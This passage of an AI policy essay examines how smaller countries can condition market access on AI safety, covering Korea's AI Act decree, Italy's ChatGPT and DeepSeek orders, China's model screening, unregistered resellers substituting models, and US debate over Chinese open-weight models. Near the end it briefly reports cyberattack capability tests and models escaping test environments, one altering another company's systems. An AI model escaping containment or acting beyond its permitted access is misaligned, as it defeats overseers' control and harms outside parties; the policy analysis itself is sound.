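American groups objected. In October 2025, CCIA (2025), a technology trade association, criticised the draft decree's rules on transparency, impact assessments and the definition of high-impact AI. BSA's *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」 시행령(안)에 관한 의견서* (2025), from an association of software companies, repeated that group's concerns in December. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025), from a think tank, argued that Korea should drop the revenue and user thresholds and apply stricter oversight only to high-impact systems, whether the provider was Korean or foreign.

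There is little evidence that any of this changed the rules. The ministry announced the grace period on 17 September 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives*, and all three documents came later. The thresholds that ITIF disliked are still in the decree. Park attributes the ministry's lenient approach mostly to domestic criticism, Korea's ambition to become a leading AI power and a worldwide turn away from strict AI laws. The American government's hostility to regulation was part of that turn, and American officials may have raised the Korean law privately in trade talks. But the United States made no public threat like the ones over digital taxes, and its International Trade Administration simply advises American companies to prepare for the Act before entering the market.

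That is probably because Korea asks for so little. A mid-sized country can evidently get a willing developer to appoint a local contact, and perhaps to hand over safety documents, without provoking the developer's home state. It is much less clear whether the country could get a developer to run a test that the developer didn't already want to run.

### What pooling adds

Smaller countries could try to get more by acting together. Suppose each of ten countries is worth $4 million a year in profit to a developer. If the developer left one of them, it would keep half of that profit through resale, so by the earlier calculation it would accept a cost of up to $2 million to stay. A set of safety evaluations costs $5 million, and preparing the results for each country's regulator costs another $60,000.

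| Countries acting together | Profit lost by leaving them all | Cost if they accept one set of tests | Cost if each wants its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 million | $5.06 million | $5.06 million |
| 3 | $6 million | $5.18 million | $15.18 million |
| 10 | $20 million | $5.6 million | $50.6 million |

No single country can get the developer to accept the tests, but three can if they agree on one set. If ten countries each insist on their own version, they get nothing, because the developer does better to leave all ten markets. Countries therefore need to agree on the tests as much as on closing their markets.

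If the developer has already run the tests for the EU, any of the ten countries could ask for the results on its own. Pooling is therefore worth the effort mainly for conditions that no large market has imposed yet. It also doesn't prevent resale, since a reseller can operate from a single country outside the group.

### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed a much more ambitious scheme called jurisdictional certification. Governments would first agree on minimum standards for civilian AI. Each country would write the standards into its own law and have its own regulator supervise local developers. A new International AI Organization would then check the country's oversight and certify the country if that oversight was good enough. It would certify only countries, not companies or individual models.

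Several international bodies already work roughly like this. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes how the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, and the International Civil Aviation Organization monitor whether countries adopt good rules and how such bodies sometimes check that countries enforce them. For AI, this arrangement means foreign inspectors needn't enter a developer's offices, which Trager and colleagues expect to reassure countries afraid of losing industrial secrets. A country too poor to supervise developers could ask the organisation to do it.

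Certified countries would penalise uncertified ones by banning imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from those countries, and could also stop selling them specialised chips. Certification is a form of equivalence, in the sense used for the EU's space law, except that one body decides for every member.

Members normally have to act together to enforce a ban on uncertified AI, because each is tempted to let its own businesses keep using that AI while the others shut it out. Trager and colleagues suggest that, after some lead time, a country should have to enforce the ban to keep its certificate. A member that left its market open would then risk losing access to all the other members' markets, so countries would instead have to act together to avoid enforcement.

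### Where certification would struggle

It would be very hard to prove that a product contains an uncertified model, or that somebody used one to make it. An inspector can test a toy's paint for lead, but if an engineer asks a chatbot for help with the software in a car's brakes, nothing in the finished car needs to show which chatbot it was. Customs officers would have to rely on a declaration from the manufacturer, who would have to rely on declarations from its suppliers. An online service could be just as hard to check, because the app may send its requests through a reseller in a third country. Auditors could check a company's cloud bills, and employees might report false declarations, but a ban on direct access to uncertified models would be far easier to enforce than a ban on everything made with their help.

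A certificate for a whole country also doesn't distinguish between careful and careless developers. A developer that tests its models thoroughly would lose its customers abroad if its government refused to join, while a careless developer in a certified country could go on selling until its own regulator caught it. The import ban is close to a bilateral levy at its maximum rate. The WTO's rules could allow the ban if every country has a fair chance of getting a certificate, but a government could still argue that a ban on cars goes further than AI safety requires.

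The biggest difficulty is that most of the best models come from two countries. If the United States and China both stayed out, the members would be banning most of the AI their people wanted to use. If one of them joined and then let its oversight weaken, the other members would be reluctant to withdraw its certificate, and everybody would know it. Anton Leicht, whose arguments Schwab and colleagues summarise, thinks that international agreements cannot bind an American government that regards control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. Trager and colleagues propose starting with a small group and expanding, but the threat of exclusion would be weakest in those early years, when the group most needed it.

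A rival could also abuse certification by voting against a country's certificate for reasons unrelated to safety, or by using the monitoring to learn how that country's companies build their models. Trager and colleagues recognise both risks and want a board that includes technical experts and countries with and without frontier developers. That might help, but it wouldn't keep politics out of a decision worth billions.

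### The case for deployer states

Smaller countries may be able to regulate local businesses instead of threatening foreign developers. Hacker and colleagues call these countries "deployer states" because their businesses adapt and use AI models built elsewhere. These businesses are numerous and within reach of local courts, and they are unlikely to include a small, powerful group that could press for lenient enforcement. A business that obeys the rules has good reason to complain about a competitor that doesn't. It may also welcome rules that require more from the developer, since it would like to share the blame when a model goes wrong.

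Ansari reaches a similar conclusion from the technical side. Of the twenty mechanisms in that review, sixteen are of some use to a single country regulating at home. The country can mandate seven directly, including licences for each deployment, filters on a model's output, checks on business customers and a way to switch the model off.

A host state could turn this into pressure on the developer, for example by allowing hospitals and banks to use only models whose developers have filed their safety evaluations. Hospitals and banks would write that requirement into their contracts, and a developer that refused would lose them as customers. The government wouldn't have to fine anyone abroad. But the pressure would be limited by how much business those hospitals and banks bring, and the rule wouldn't cover people who use a chatbot at home.

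A government can also try to gain bargaining power by buying a lot of AI, but Hacker and colleagues are unsure that this would work. For risks that only developers can reduce, they recommend that deployer states form coalitions in the bodies that write international technical standards. Each country's standards organisation usually has one vote there, so in principle Kenya has as much say as the United States. Under the EU's AI Act, a company can show compliance by following a recognised standard, so a standard shaped by small countries could come to bind developers that sell in the EU. This way of gaining influence seems less harmful to small countries than closing their own markets, though it takes years and requires experts they may not have.

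### Who needs whom?

One objection is that these countries need AI more than its developers need them. A developer with worldwide revenue of $20 billion would barely notice losing $20 million from one country, while hospitals and companies there might lose a tool they use every day. Leicht argues that countries without a frontier developer suffer the disruption from AI and get few of the gains. In Leicht's view, using their laws to restrain frontier development never achieved much and now does harm, so they should concentrate on how people use AI. This position is closer to that of Hacker and colleagues than it sounds, since both want these countries to regulate AI use at home.

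Some governments find the reply convincing. Britain has a much-admired institute for testing AI and a bigger economy than Korea's, yet it has ruled out an AI law of its own. The headline of *AI 경고 쏟아져도 독자 규제법 선 그은 英* (진, 2026) quotes the fear that such a law would probably only cut off access to the most advanced AI.

A small country is right to fear driving developers away if every leading one would leave. If only one would, the country loses just the difference in value between that developer's model and the next best. Suppose local businesses gain $100 million a year from their favourite model and would gain $90 million from its closest rival. Barring the favourite costs them $10 million a year, plus the trouble of switching. A condition that at least one good developer will meet is therefore much safer than it looks, and it gives the others a reason to comply before their customers move.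 Korea's representative rule is such a condition, because Anthropic has already met it. If all the leading developers would refuse a demand, a small country has more to lose than they do.

### Joint schemes so far

The EU is the only clear case of smaller markets using their combined market access to make developers test their models, and Hacker and colleagues cite its AI Act as an example of deployer states cooperating. Other groups of countries would find it hard to copy because the EU's 27 members already had a single market, a common court and decades of shared product rules before they regulated AI.

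Elsewhere, cooperation has mostly stopped short of conditions on access. Government testing institutes take part in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which can help them agree on methods but can't bar a model from any market. Eleven countries from outside the Council of Europe helped negotiate its 2024 treaty on AI, but none were African. Cameroon and Ghana joined the Council's AI committee as observers only in 2025, after others had settled the text. Schwab and colleagues also describe a Chatham House study predicting that meaningful coordination will come only after a cross-border AI crisis.

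Parts of a more modest scheme already exist. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of national policies, gives countries credit for belonging to international arrangements under which they accept one another's accreditation of laboratories and certifiers. These arrangements long predate today's AI models. If countries used them for safety evaluations, an accredited laboratory in Seoul could test a model once and regulators in Nairobi and Santiago could accept the result, which would meet the need for a single set of tests. But Schwab and colleagues found that governments had given almost none of the evaluation bodies in their study any power to act on their findings, so each country would still have to pass a law making market access depend on the test results.

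## Italy and China: what users did when AI services were closed to them

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used an existing law, the GDPR, to order OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Nobody can use ChatGPT without giving OpenAI some personal data, so the order amounted to a ban. In January 2025 the Garante issued a similar order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which said that European law did not apply to it. China bars chatbots that its regulator has not approved, and the leading American developers refuse to serve the country anyway. These cases provide most of the evidence on leakage, the use that continues after a supplier is shut out.

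### Four weeks without ChatGPT

The Garante acted ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT. It also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and OpenAI had 20 days to explain how it was complying. OpenAI blocked users in Italy almost immediately. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, as The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy but OpenAI still under review* (2023) reports.

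OpenAI offered to meet the Garante on 3 April, and its top managers spoke to the authority's board by video two days later. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) then set nine conditions, which the table groups by subject.

| What OpenAI had to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Explain how it uses personal data in training, and show this to users in Italy | 30 April |
| Let people object to the use of their data, and correct or erase false statements about them | 30 April |
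| Stop relying on its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data | 30 April |
| Ask users in Italy their age and turn away those under 18 | 30 April |
| Run an information campaign in the Italian media | 15 May |
| Submit a plan for proper age checks, to begin by 30 September | 31 May |

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, according to The Hill's *OpenAI* (2023), four weeks after the block and 17 days after the Garante set its terms. Some of the changes also applied outside Italy. The Garante had asked for a way to opt out of training "at least" for users connecting from Italy, but OpenAI gave an opt-out form to all European users, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. Other European regulators therefore did not have to make any threats to get the form for their own users.

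The Garante had less success once ChatGPT was back. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for several violations, including failing to report the data breach and training without a proven legal basis. It also accused OpenAI of never running the information campaign, which was due after the service returned. A host state that agrees to reopen its market in exchange for promises should probably require the developer to fulfil the most important ones before the market reopens.

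Rome's ordinary court (Tribunale di Roma, 2026) annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 because the Garante had lost the authority to decide the case. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country of a company's main EU office takes the lead in cross-border cases. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary six days before the ban, and the Irish regulator recognised it as OpenAI's European base in February 2024. The Garante had opened its case three weeks before that recognition and argued that it could still punish violations that were already over. The judge held that if a company acquires a European base while a case is still undecided, the case must move to the regulator there.

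Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". Closing the market produced changes within a month, whereas the fine took 19 months to impose and did not stand. But the ban worked on a company that was already preparing to do business in Europe.

### The order that DeepSeek did not accept

People around the world downloaded DeepSeek's chatbot app millions of times within a few days in January 2025. On 28 January the Garante asked the two companies that run it what they did with users' data. They answered the next day that they had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that they had removed the app from Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to them.

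The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) rejected the companies' claim that the GDPR did not apply to them, because DeepSeek plainly offered its service to people in Italy. It found that they had broken the GDPR by, among other things, storing data in China without the required safeguards and failing to appoint an EU representative. The Garante ordered them to stop processing the data of people in Italy at once and opened an investigation. Its press release, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), called the companies' reply "entirely unsatisfactory".

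The order bound only the two companies and did not require internet providers to block DeepSeek, although the Garante announced in its press release headline that it was blocking the service. On the day it issued the order, the Garante found that the app was gone from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but the website still worked and existing users could log in. New registrations were restricted, which DeepSeek attributed to cyberattacks. Other companies could still run their copies of DeepSeek's open-weight models on their own servers, as American firms do with several Chinese models.

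Ten months later, DeepSeek's website was evidently still answering Italians. On 10 December 2025, officials at Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, asked it in Italian how it was and whether it could explain Pythagoras's theorem, and it replied to both questions.

They were testing it for a separate case under consumer law. In April 2025 the AGCM had accused DeepSeek of not warning users clearly enough about hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots present as fact. This time DeepSeek negotiated, attending a hearing in September and revising its offer twice. The AGCM accepted the revised offer on 16 December and closed the case without finding a violation (AGCM, 2025). DeepSeek promised permanent warnings in Italian, an Italian translation of its terms of use, and technical work to make hallucinations rarer.

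The AGCM described the translated site as the first version DeepSeek had customised for a particular country. A longer Italian warning had already appeared by January 2026, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026).

The Garante had forbidden DeepSeek to handle Italians' data, while the AGCM was making it warn them properly. A third Italian authority, the communications regulator AGCOM, thought the chatbot was a search engine and therefore fell under its own remit through the EU's Digital Services Act. The AGCM disagreed, partly because DeepSeek answers many questions without searching. In a July 2026 review, the Garante (2026) listed its order among the main events of 2025, and the order apparently remains in force.

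DeepSeek promised the AGCM that it would show the Italian terms to anyone with an Italian internet address. To do that, it must be able to recognise those users, so it could also refuse them service if it wanted to obey the Garante. Starlink's warning message in Persian similarly suggested that SpaceX knew which terminals were in Iran.

### Why OpenAI bargained

By the earlier rule, a developer complies if complying costs less than the profit it would lose by leaving. OpenAI had a lot to lose, as it had sold subscriptions since February 2023 and had just founded its Irish company. The GDPR is the same law throughout the EU, and the national regulators soon set up a joint task force on ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore risked trouble across the EU, which it could avoid mostly by publishing notices and adding forms.

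DeepSeek had much less at stake. According to the AGCM, it had no offices outside China, did no commercial advertising in Italy, and offered its chatbot free. It had no subscriptions to lose by ignoring the Garante and no local assets that the regulator could seize. Complying could also have been expensive, since DeepSeek might have had to change where and how it stored Europeans' data.

DeepSeek's agreement with the AGCM is more informative, because the company complied this time although it still had almost no income in Italy. The small effort the promises required explains this better than fear of a fine. The AGCM could impose up to €10 million for breaking them, but would have had the same difficulty collecting it as the Garante. Fang Liang of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told reporters that the changes to the website were fairly easy, while the technical improvements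 were "harder to guarantee". DeepSeek presumably wanted fewer hallucinations anyway, and it may have hoped for business in Europe later.

A host state that wants safety evaluations from a developer like DeepSeek should therefore start by asking for results the developer already has. Sending them takes about as much work as translating a web page. An order to run new tests or let foreign inspectors examine the model would be closer to what the Garante demanded and would probably get a similar response.

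### What happened to programmers

The sudden loss of ChatGPT in Italy gave economists a natural experiment. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed about 8,200 programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. About 1,800 were in Italy and the rest were in Austria and France, where ChatGPT still worked. The economists compared the change in activity in Italy with the change in the other two countries over the same days, so that anything affecting all three alike, such as the approach of Easter, should cancel out.

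Researchers found that during the first two working days of the block, Italian programmers who belonged to a company or other organisation became about 50 per cent less likely to publish a release, a finished version of a program. The effect then disappeared. There was no clear change in broader measures of activity or among programmers without an organisation.

The estimated 50 per cent fall is based on few people. Roughly 960 of the Italians belonged to an organisation, and on an average day about 2.4 per cent of such programmers published a release. That is about 23 people a day, so a 50 per cent fall means about 12 fewer. The published margin of error is therefore wide, ranging from a fall of about 9 per cent to one of about 91 per cent.

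A year later the two economists replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which reached a different conclusion. It used data on more than 36,000 programmers, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at a wider range of work. Experienced programmers' overall output did not fall systematically, though they did slightly less of the routine work, such as fixing bugs. Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10 per cent more likely to record some output on the first two working days, and the quality of their work rose.

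The likely reason is that ChatGPT was often wrong about code in 2023 and beginners often missed its mistakes. In a test the economists cite, it got 52 per cent of 517 programming questions wrong, and people overlooked the errors 39 per cent of the time. Today's models write most of the code at some leading AI companies, so a similar block would presumably do much more harm.

*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the Italian block, estimates that programmers' productivity fell by 8.7 per cent in the first week. The estimates differ partly because "output" can mean a finished program, a small correction or any activity. They suggest that the block was not an economic disaster, but it is hard to say much more.

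### How many Italians got round the block?

The 2023 paper also looked for signs that Italians were getting round the block, which people usually do with a virtual private network (VPN). The economists used other EU countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the block. On the first working day of the block, Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than expected on a scale of 0 to 100, and they averaged 21 points higher over the week. Use of the less detectable version of Tor, a network for anonymous browsing, rose by about 10 per cent, while use of ordinary Tor hardly changed.

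*Beyond Code* likewise reports that searches for VPNs rose during the block and returned to normal afterwards, so the block probably caused the rise. But searches are a poor measure of how many people used VPNs. People who already have a VPN don't need to search for one, and those who find one stop searching, so falling searches later in the week could mean that people had given up or that they had succeeded. In their 2024 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky call their own evidence of circumvention "tentative".

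Nobody seems to have measured what share of Italian use continued. The studies of output can't supply the number either, because leakage hides part of the effect they are trying to measure. If a share $L$ of users keeps access, and losing access lowers a user's output by $E$, the average fall across all users is

$$\text{measured fall} = (1-L)\,E$$

A measured fall in output of 8.7 per cent could mean that 30 per cent of users kept access and the others lost 12.4 per cent, or that 60 per cent kept access and the others lost 21.8 per cent. *Beyond Code* uses only the first week of the block for this estimate, to limit the problem, but people had started looking for VPNs by the first working day.

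### What a short block can show

OpenAI closed its service to users in Italy almost overnight, and some of them began looking for a way around the block by the next working day. A regulator that relies on a yearly survey to detect circumvention will find out far too late.

Italy's four-week block of ChatGPT is weak evidence about what a permanent ban would do. The Garante announced the terms for ChatGPT's return within two weeks, so many people could wait. Four weeks is also a short time for resellers to set up a service and find customers. Programmers are probably better than most people at getting round a block, so their behaviour is a poor guide to what a hospital clerk or a pensioner would do.

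Leakage also depends on what alternatives users have. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that uses OpenAI's technology, stayed available to programmers throughout Italy's ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky also mention Claude and Bard as alternatives, but neither had launched in the EU by then. Someone who loses a chatbot today can choose among several other good ones, which should reduce the demand for VPNs. But people rely on AI far more than they did in 2023, and a permanent ban would give them time to learn how to get around it, so leakage could be higher or lower than it was in Italy.

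### China's screening of AI services

China provides evidence over a longer period, and it has a formal market-access condition for AI. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), any developer, Chinese or foreign, must submit its model to the Cyberspace Administration of China and show that it passes strict content controls before offering it to the public there.

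The rules, which date from 2023, cover services for the public in mainland China but not models that a company or laboratory uses only internally. A developer whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 kinds of risk to examine, starting with political content, such as calls to overthrow the state, and going on to discrimination, infringement of copyright and trade secrets, and violations of privacy. Testers ask the model a sample of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of harmless ones.

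This procedure is close to what a host state concerned about safety might want. The test comes before release, has numerical pass marks and applies to foreign developers. It also sensibly limits refusals of harmless questions, because a model that refused everything would otherwise pass. But the test mainly covers what a model may say, not whether the model could help someone cause serious harm. The Chinese rules show that a large country can make pre-release testing routine, and that a government can easily use such testing for censorship.

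### Two barriers, not one

American companies themselves put up a second barrier to Chinese users. OpenAI doesn't allow direct access to its API from China, Russia or Iran, and warns that it may suspend accounts that use or resell the API from unsupported countries. Anthropic forbids sales in regions it doesn't support. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues describe these policies in a study of unofficial resellers, and say companies restrict access for legal and security reasons.

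Both OpenAI and the Chinese government keep ChatGPT out of China, so removing one barrier would leave the other in place. OpenAI would still turn away Chinese customers if the Cyberspace Administration approved ChatGPT, and the government, which Kreitmeir and Raschky say had banned ChatGPT even before Italy did, could keep blocking it if OpenAI started selling in China.

This also limits what China can demand. Threatening exclusion gives it no leverage over a company that has already decided to stay away, so its screening puts pressure mainly on Chinese developers and on foreign ones that want to enter. Other host states can lose leverage in the same way, without choosing to, if a developer or its home government decides that the country is too risky to serve.

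The two barriers also make the evidence on leakage harder to interpret. A researcher in Shanghai who uses an American model has got past both, and the researcher's published work does not show which was the greater obstacle.

### ChatGPT in scientific papers

To detect use despite the barriers, *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) looked for traces of ChatGPT in the text of preprints, scientific papers posted online before journal review, and compared countries with and without legal access. According to its subtitle, scientists use ChatGPT more in countries where it is prohibited.

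The study's results are less clear than its subtitle suggests. Among 15,299 papers from the preprint server arXiv, estimated ChatGPT use was 2.2 percentage points higher in countries without access, after adjusting for each paper's subject and month. In a smaller sample of 2,220 papers, labelled "clean" in the study, it was 2.1 points lower in those countries, a difference that could be due to chance. The restrictions may therefore have reduced use somewhat or not at all.

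Higher use of ChatGPT in countries without legal access could have causes other than prohibition. English is a foreign language for most scientists in China and Russia, so they have more reason than Americans to want help writing it. Some also have co-authors in countries where ChatGPT is legal. The fair comparison is with the same scientists under legal access, and they might have used ChatGPT even more then. Still, an effective barrier should have made use much lower in countries without access, and neither sample clearly shows that.

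### Buying access from a reseller

Many people who are cut off from American AI services pay a local intermediary that claims to pass their requests on to the developer's official model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call these intermediaries "shadow APIs" in *Real Money, Fake Models*, the first systematic audit of them.

The researchers began with papers from two leading AI conferences in 2024. Of the 92 projects that had public code and used a commercial language model, 21 (23 per cent) used at least one shadow API. They then traced those services to other projects and found 17 shadow APIs in 187 papers, 116 of which had passed peer review. Most of these papers' authors worked at institutions in places such as China, where access to some models is restricted.

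These figures show that resale is common among people who really want a specific model, but they don't measure leakage in China as a whole. AI researchers have an unusual need for particular American models, while an ordinary user in China can choose a good Chinese chatbot and has much less reason to use a reseller. Some researchers also buy from resellers to save money, including in countries where the official service is available.

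Zhang and colleagues then tested whether buyers got the models they paid for. They examined eight models on each of three popular services, 24 offers in all. They used a "fingerprint" test, sending carefully chosen questions to a model and comparing its answers with those of known models.

| Result of the fingerprint test | Offers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to match the named model | 11 | 45.8% |
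| Differed substantially from the official model | 3 | 12.5% |
| Neither problem | 10 | 41.7% |

A failed test is evidence that the reseller substituted another model, but not proof, because such tests are probabilistic. Zhang and colleagues also warn against applying the result to the 14 services they didn't audit. A reseller whose offer passed could still switch to another model at any time.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent of a set of medical exam questions correctly through the official API, but what was supposedly the same model answered only about 37 per cent correctly through all three resellers.

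These substitutions make resale less valuable to a developer deciding whether to leave a market. If a reseller substitutes a cheaper model, the customer believes they are still using the developer's model, but the developer gets nothing. Up to 11 of the 24 offers on the audited services may have been of that kind. A developer that leaves should therefore expect to keep a smaller share of its profit than the apparent use of its model suggests, which gives it slightly more reason to accept a host state's conditions.

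### What resale does to safety duties

Resale causes a more serious problem for the host state. A developer that serves people directly has an account for each user and can warn, suspend or investigate them individually. When it serves a reseller, it may see a single account shared by thousands of people. If one of them asks for help shutting down a hospital's computers, the developer can close the reseller's account, but that cuts off everyone else too, and the attacker can buy access from another reseller the same day.

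The resellers are hard for a regulator to work with. Individuals without a clear public identity ran 15 of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues found, and only one service had a valid corporate registration. Four of the 17 had closed by the time the study appeared. A reseller that breaks the developer's terms also has a strong reason not to tell the developer about an accident.

Incident reporting depends on somebody telling the developer. Under the EU's Code of Practice, for example, the deadline for a report begins when a developer learns that its model was involved in a serious incident. If a patient in an excluded country follows bad advice from a resold model and dies, the developer may never find out. The patient's own government won't find out either if it has no contact with the reseller, and nobody knows how many incidents go unreported this way.

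Some reports that do get through will blame the wrong model. A doctor who received dangerous advice from something sold as Gemini might complain to Google, whose engineers would search for a fault their model doesn't have. Safety evaluations lose their value for the same reason, since the official model's passing results don't show whether the reseller's substitute is safe. Zhang and colleagues found that the resold services' scores for harmful answers ranged from slightly below those of the official models to nearly twice as high.

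Excluding a developer can therefore reduce harm much less than it reduces use. Suppose an AI service causes ten serious incidents a year in a country, and the developer reports eight of them. The government bars the service, but 40 per cent of use continues through resellers, who substitute models that cause incidents twice as often. Incidents fall only from ten to eight a year ($10 \times 0.4 \times 2$), and the government receives no reports of them. If only 10 per cent of use continued, there would be two incidents a year, and exclusion would look far more worthwhile even without reports.

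A host state can improve these odds by making honest resale easy. Zhang and colleagues distinguish shadow APIs from documented channels, such as cloud companies that sell OpenAI's models openly. A documented reseller has a legal identity, issues invoices and names the source of its models. The host state could require it to verify which model it is selling, keep a contact for complaints and report serious incidents to the developer and the regulator. Some customers would still choose the cheapest anonymous service, but a hospital or a university could be expected to use a registered one, and accidents there would then be reported to someone able to act on them.

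## The United States and Chinese open-weight models

Unlike resellers of a closed model, companies that run a downloaded open-weight model don't depend on its developer for continued supply. Many American companies run Chinese open-weight models, and in the summer of 2026 the release of one, Kimi K3, led American officials to consider shutting such models out of the American market. The United States probably has more market power than any other host state, so this case is a good test of how much a market-access condition can achieve when anyone can copy the model.

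### Kimi K3 and Washington's response

Moonshot AI, a start-up in Beijing, released K3 on 16 July 2026. The model scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less to use than comparable American models. On 27 July Moonshot published the model's weights, its 2.8 trillion numerical parameters, for anyone to download.

American officials immediately accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable 5, which means training a model on the stronger model's outputs. Moonshot denied it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted by Just Security, thought the timing made distillation from Fable 5 unlikely. Stan (2026), in *White House*, reports that a White House official also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia's boss disagreed.

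According to Just Security, officials then discussed many measures, including a national emergency declaration to restrict transactions, a ban on use in government systems, and disclosure requirements. They also discussed applying export controls to what American companies take in from abroad, even though those rules were written for goods leaving the country. In response, 179 AI companies signed a letter asking the administration not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon joined later, even though some of them sell closed models that compete with K3.

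The administration has restricted very little since. Even before K3, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply with certain goods without a licence. Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026) reports that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. By 20 November it was considering a milder measure, which would require companies to state on their websites which Chinese models they use. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters story, describes this as a "name and shame" campaign and says officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies.

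Congress has concentrated on what the government buys. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two bills. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using models made by "foreign entities of concern" or buying software built on them. A section of the Senate's draft defence bill would keep the models of ten named developers, including Moonshot, out of the Department of Defense. According to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), the full House had passed its own version of the defence bill by mid-October, but the Senate's had got only as far as the Armed Services Committee.

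Restricting the computing Moonshot buys is the measure most likely to hurt it. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the administration issued rules in November to restrict remote access to advanced American chips. Moonshot usually takes six months between major releases, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that it expects to need 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing. That would delay its next model but would not affect K3. A government could, however, offer computing in exchange for safety tests.

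### What the government testers found

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested K3 and published their findings on 23 July, a week after its release and four days before its weights could be downloaded. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* concludes that K3 was well behind the best models at cyberattacks but ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the most capable open-weight model in this area.

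ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 known flaws into a working attack. The flaws are in the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. K3 never achieved the most serious result, arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The strongest models achieved it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

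The other test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the strongest American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If the true rate is 10 per cent, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The simulated network had no defenders, and its designers had built in a path for the attack.

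K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The American closed models ran without their safeguards, so the comparison shows the models' capabilities rather than what customers can get them to do.

K3 would have failed an entry test that required a model never to complete the network attack, but it would probably have passed one that only required a model to be no more capable than those already on sale, because four publicly released closed models had already completed the attack. The first test is easier to defend for an open-weight model, because its developer can't watch for attacks or close accounts when the model runs on other people's servers.

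UK AISI and CAISI ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they reported nothing on biological weapons or loss of control. Their findings also went out of date quickly. In September, an American developer found that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu, the Chinese company behind GLM-5.2, could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites this finding in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, and adds that removing such a model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

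### Admission by test

Just Security proposes to admit any sufficiently capable model, American or foreign, open or closed, only after it passes tests for three dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and escape from human control. A regulator could withdraw a model later if continued testing revealed a flaw. Equal treatment would make the rule much easier to defend at the WTO than a ban on Chinese models.

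Proposals differ on who would run the tests. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry body modelled on the one that supervises American stockbrokers. A bill called the Great American AI Act would have CAISI run a network of vetted auditors. An article in Just Security suggested that a neutral international agency might be best, and expressed hope that China would help set one up.

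The United States already has a voluntary review, under an executive order of 2 June 2026 that invites developers of the most advanced models to give the government access for up to 30 days before release. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review apparently leaves out open-weight models. According to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*, the administration still had not published the framework for the review by October, and it was unclear which models were covered.

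MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, argues that the gap makes little sense, using Meta as an example. During a security test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, which could then skip the review even if it has the same fault. Security researchers say K3 has also escaped from a test environment, but did not break into anyone's systems.

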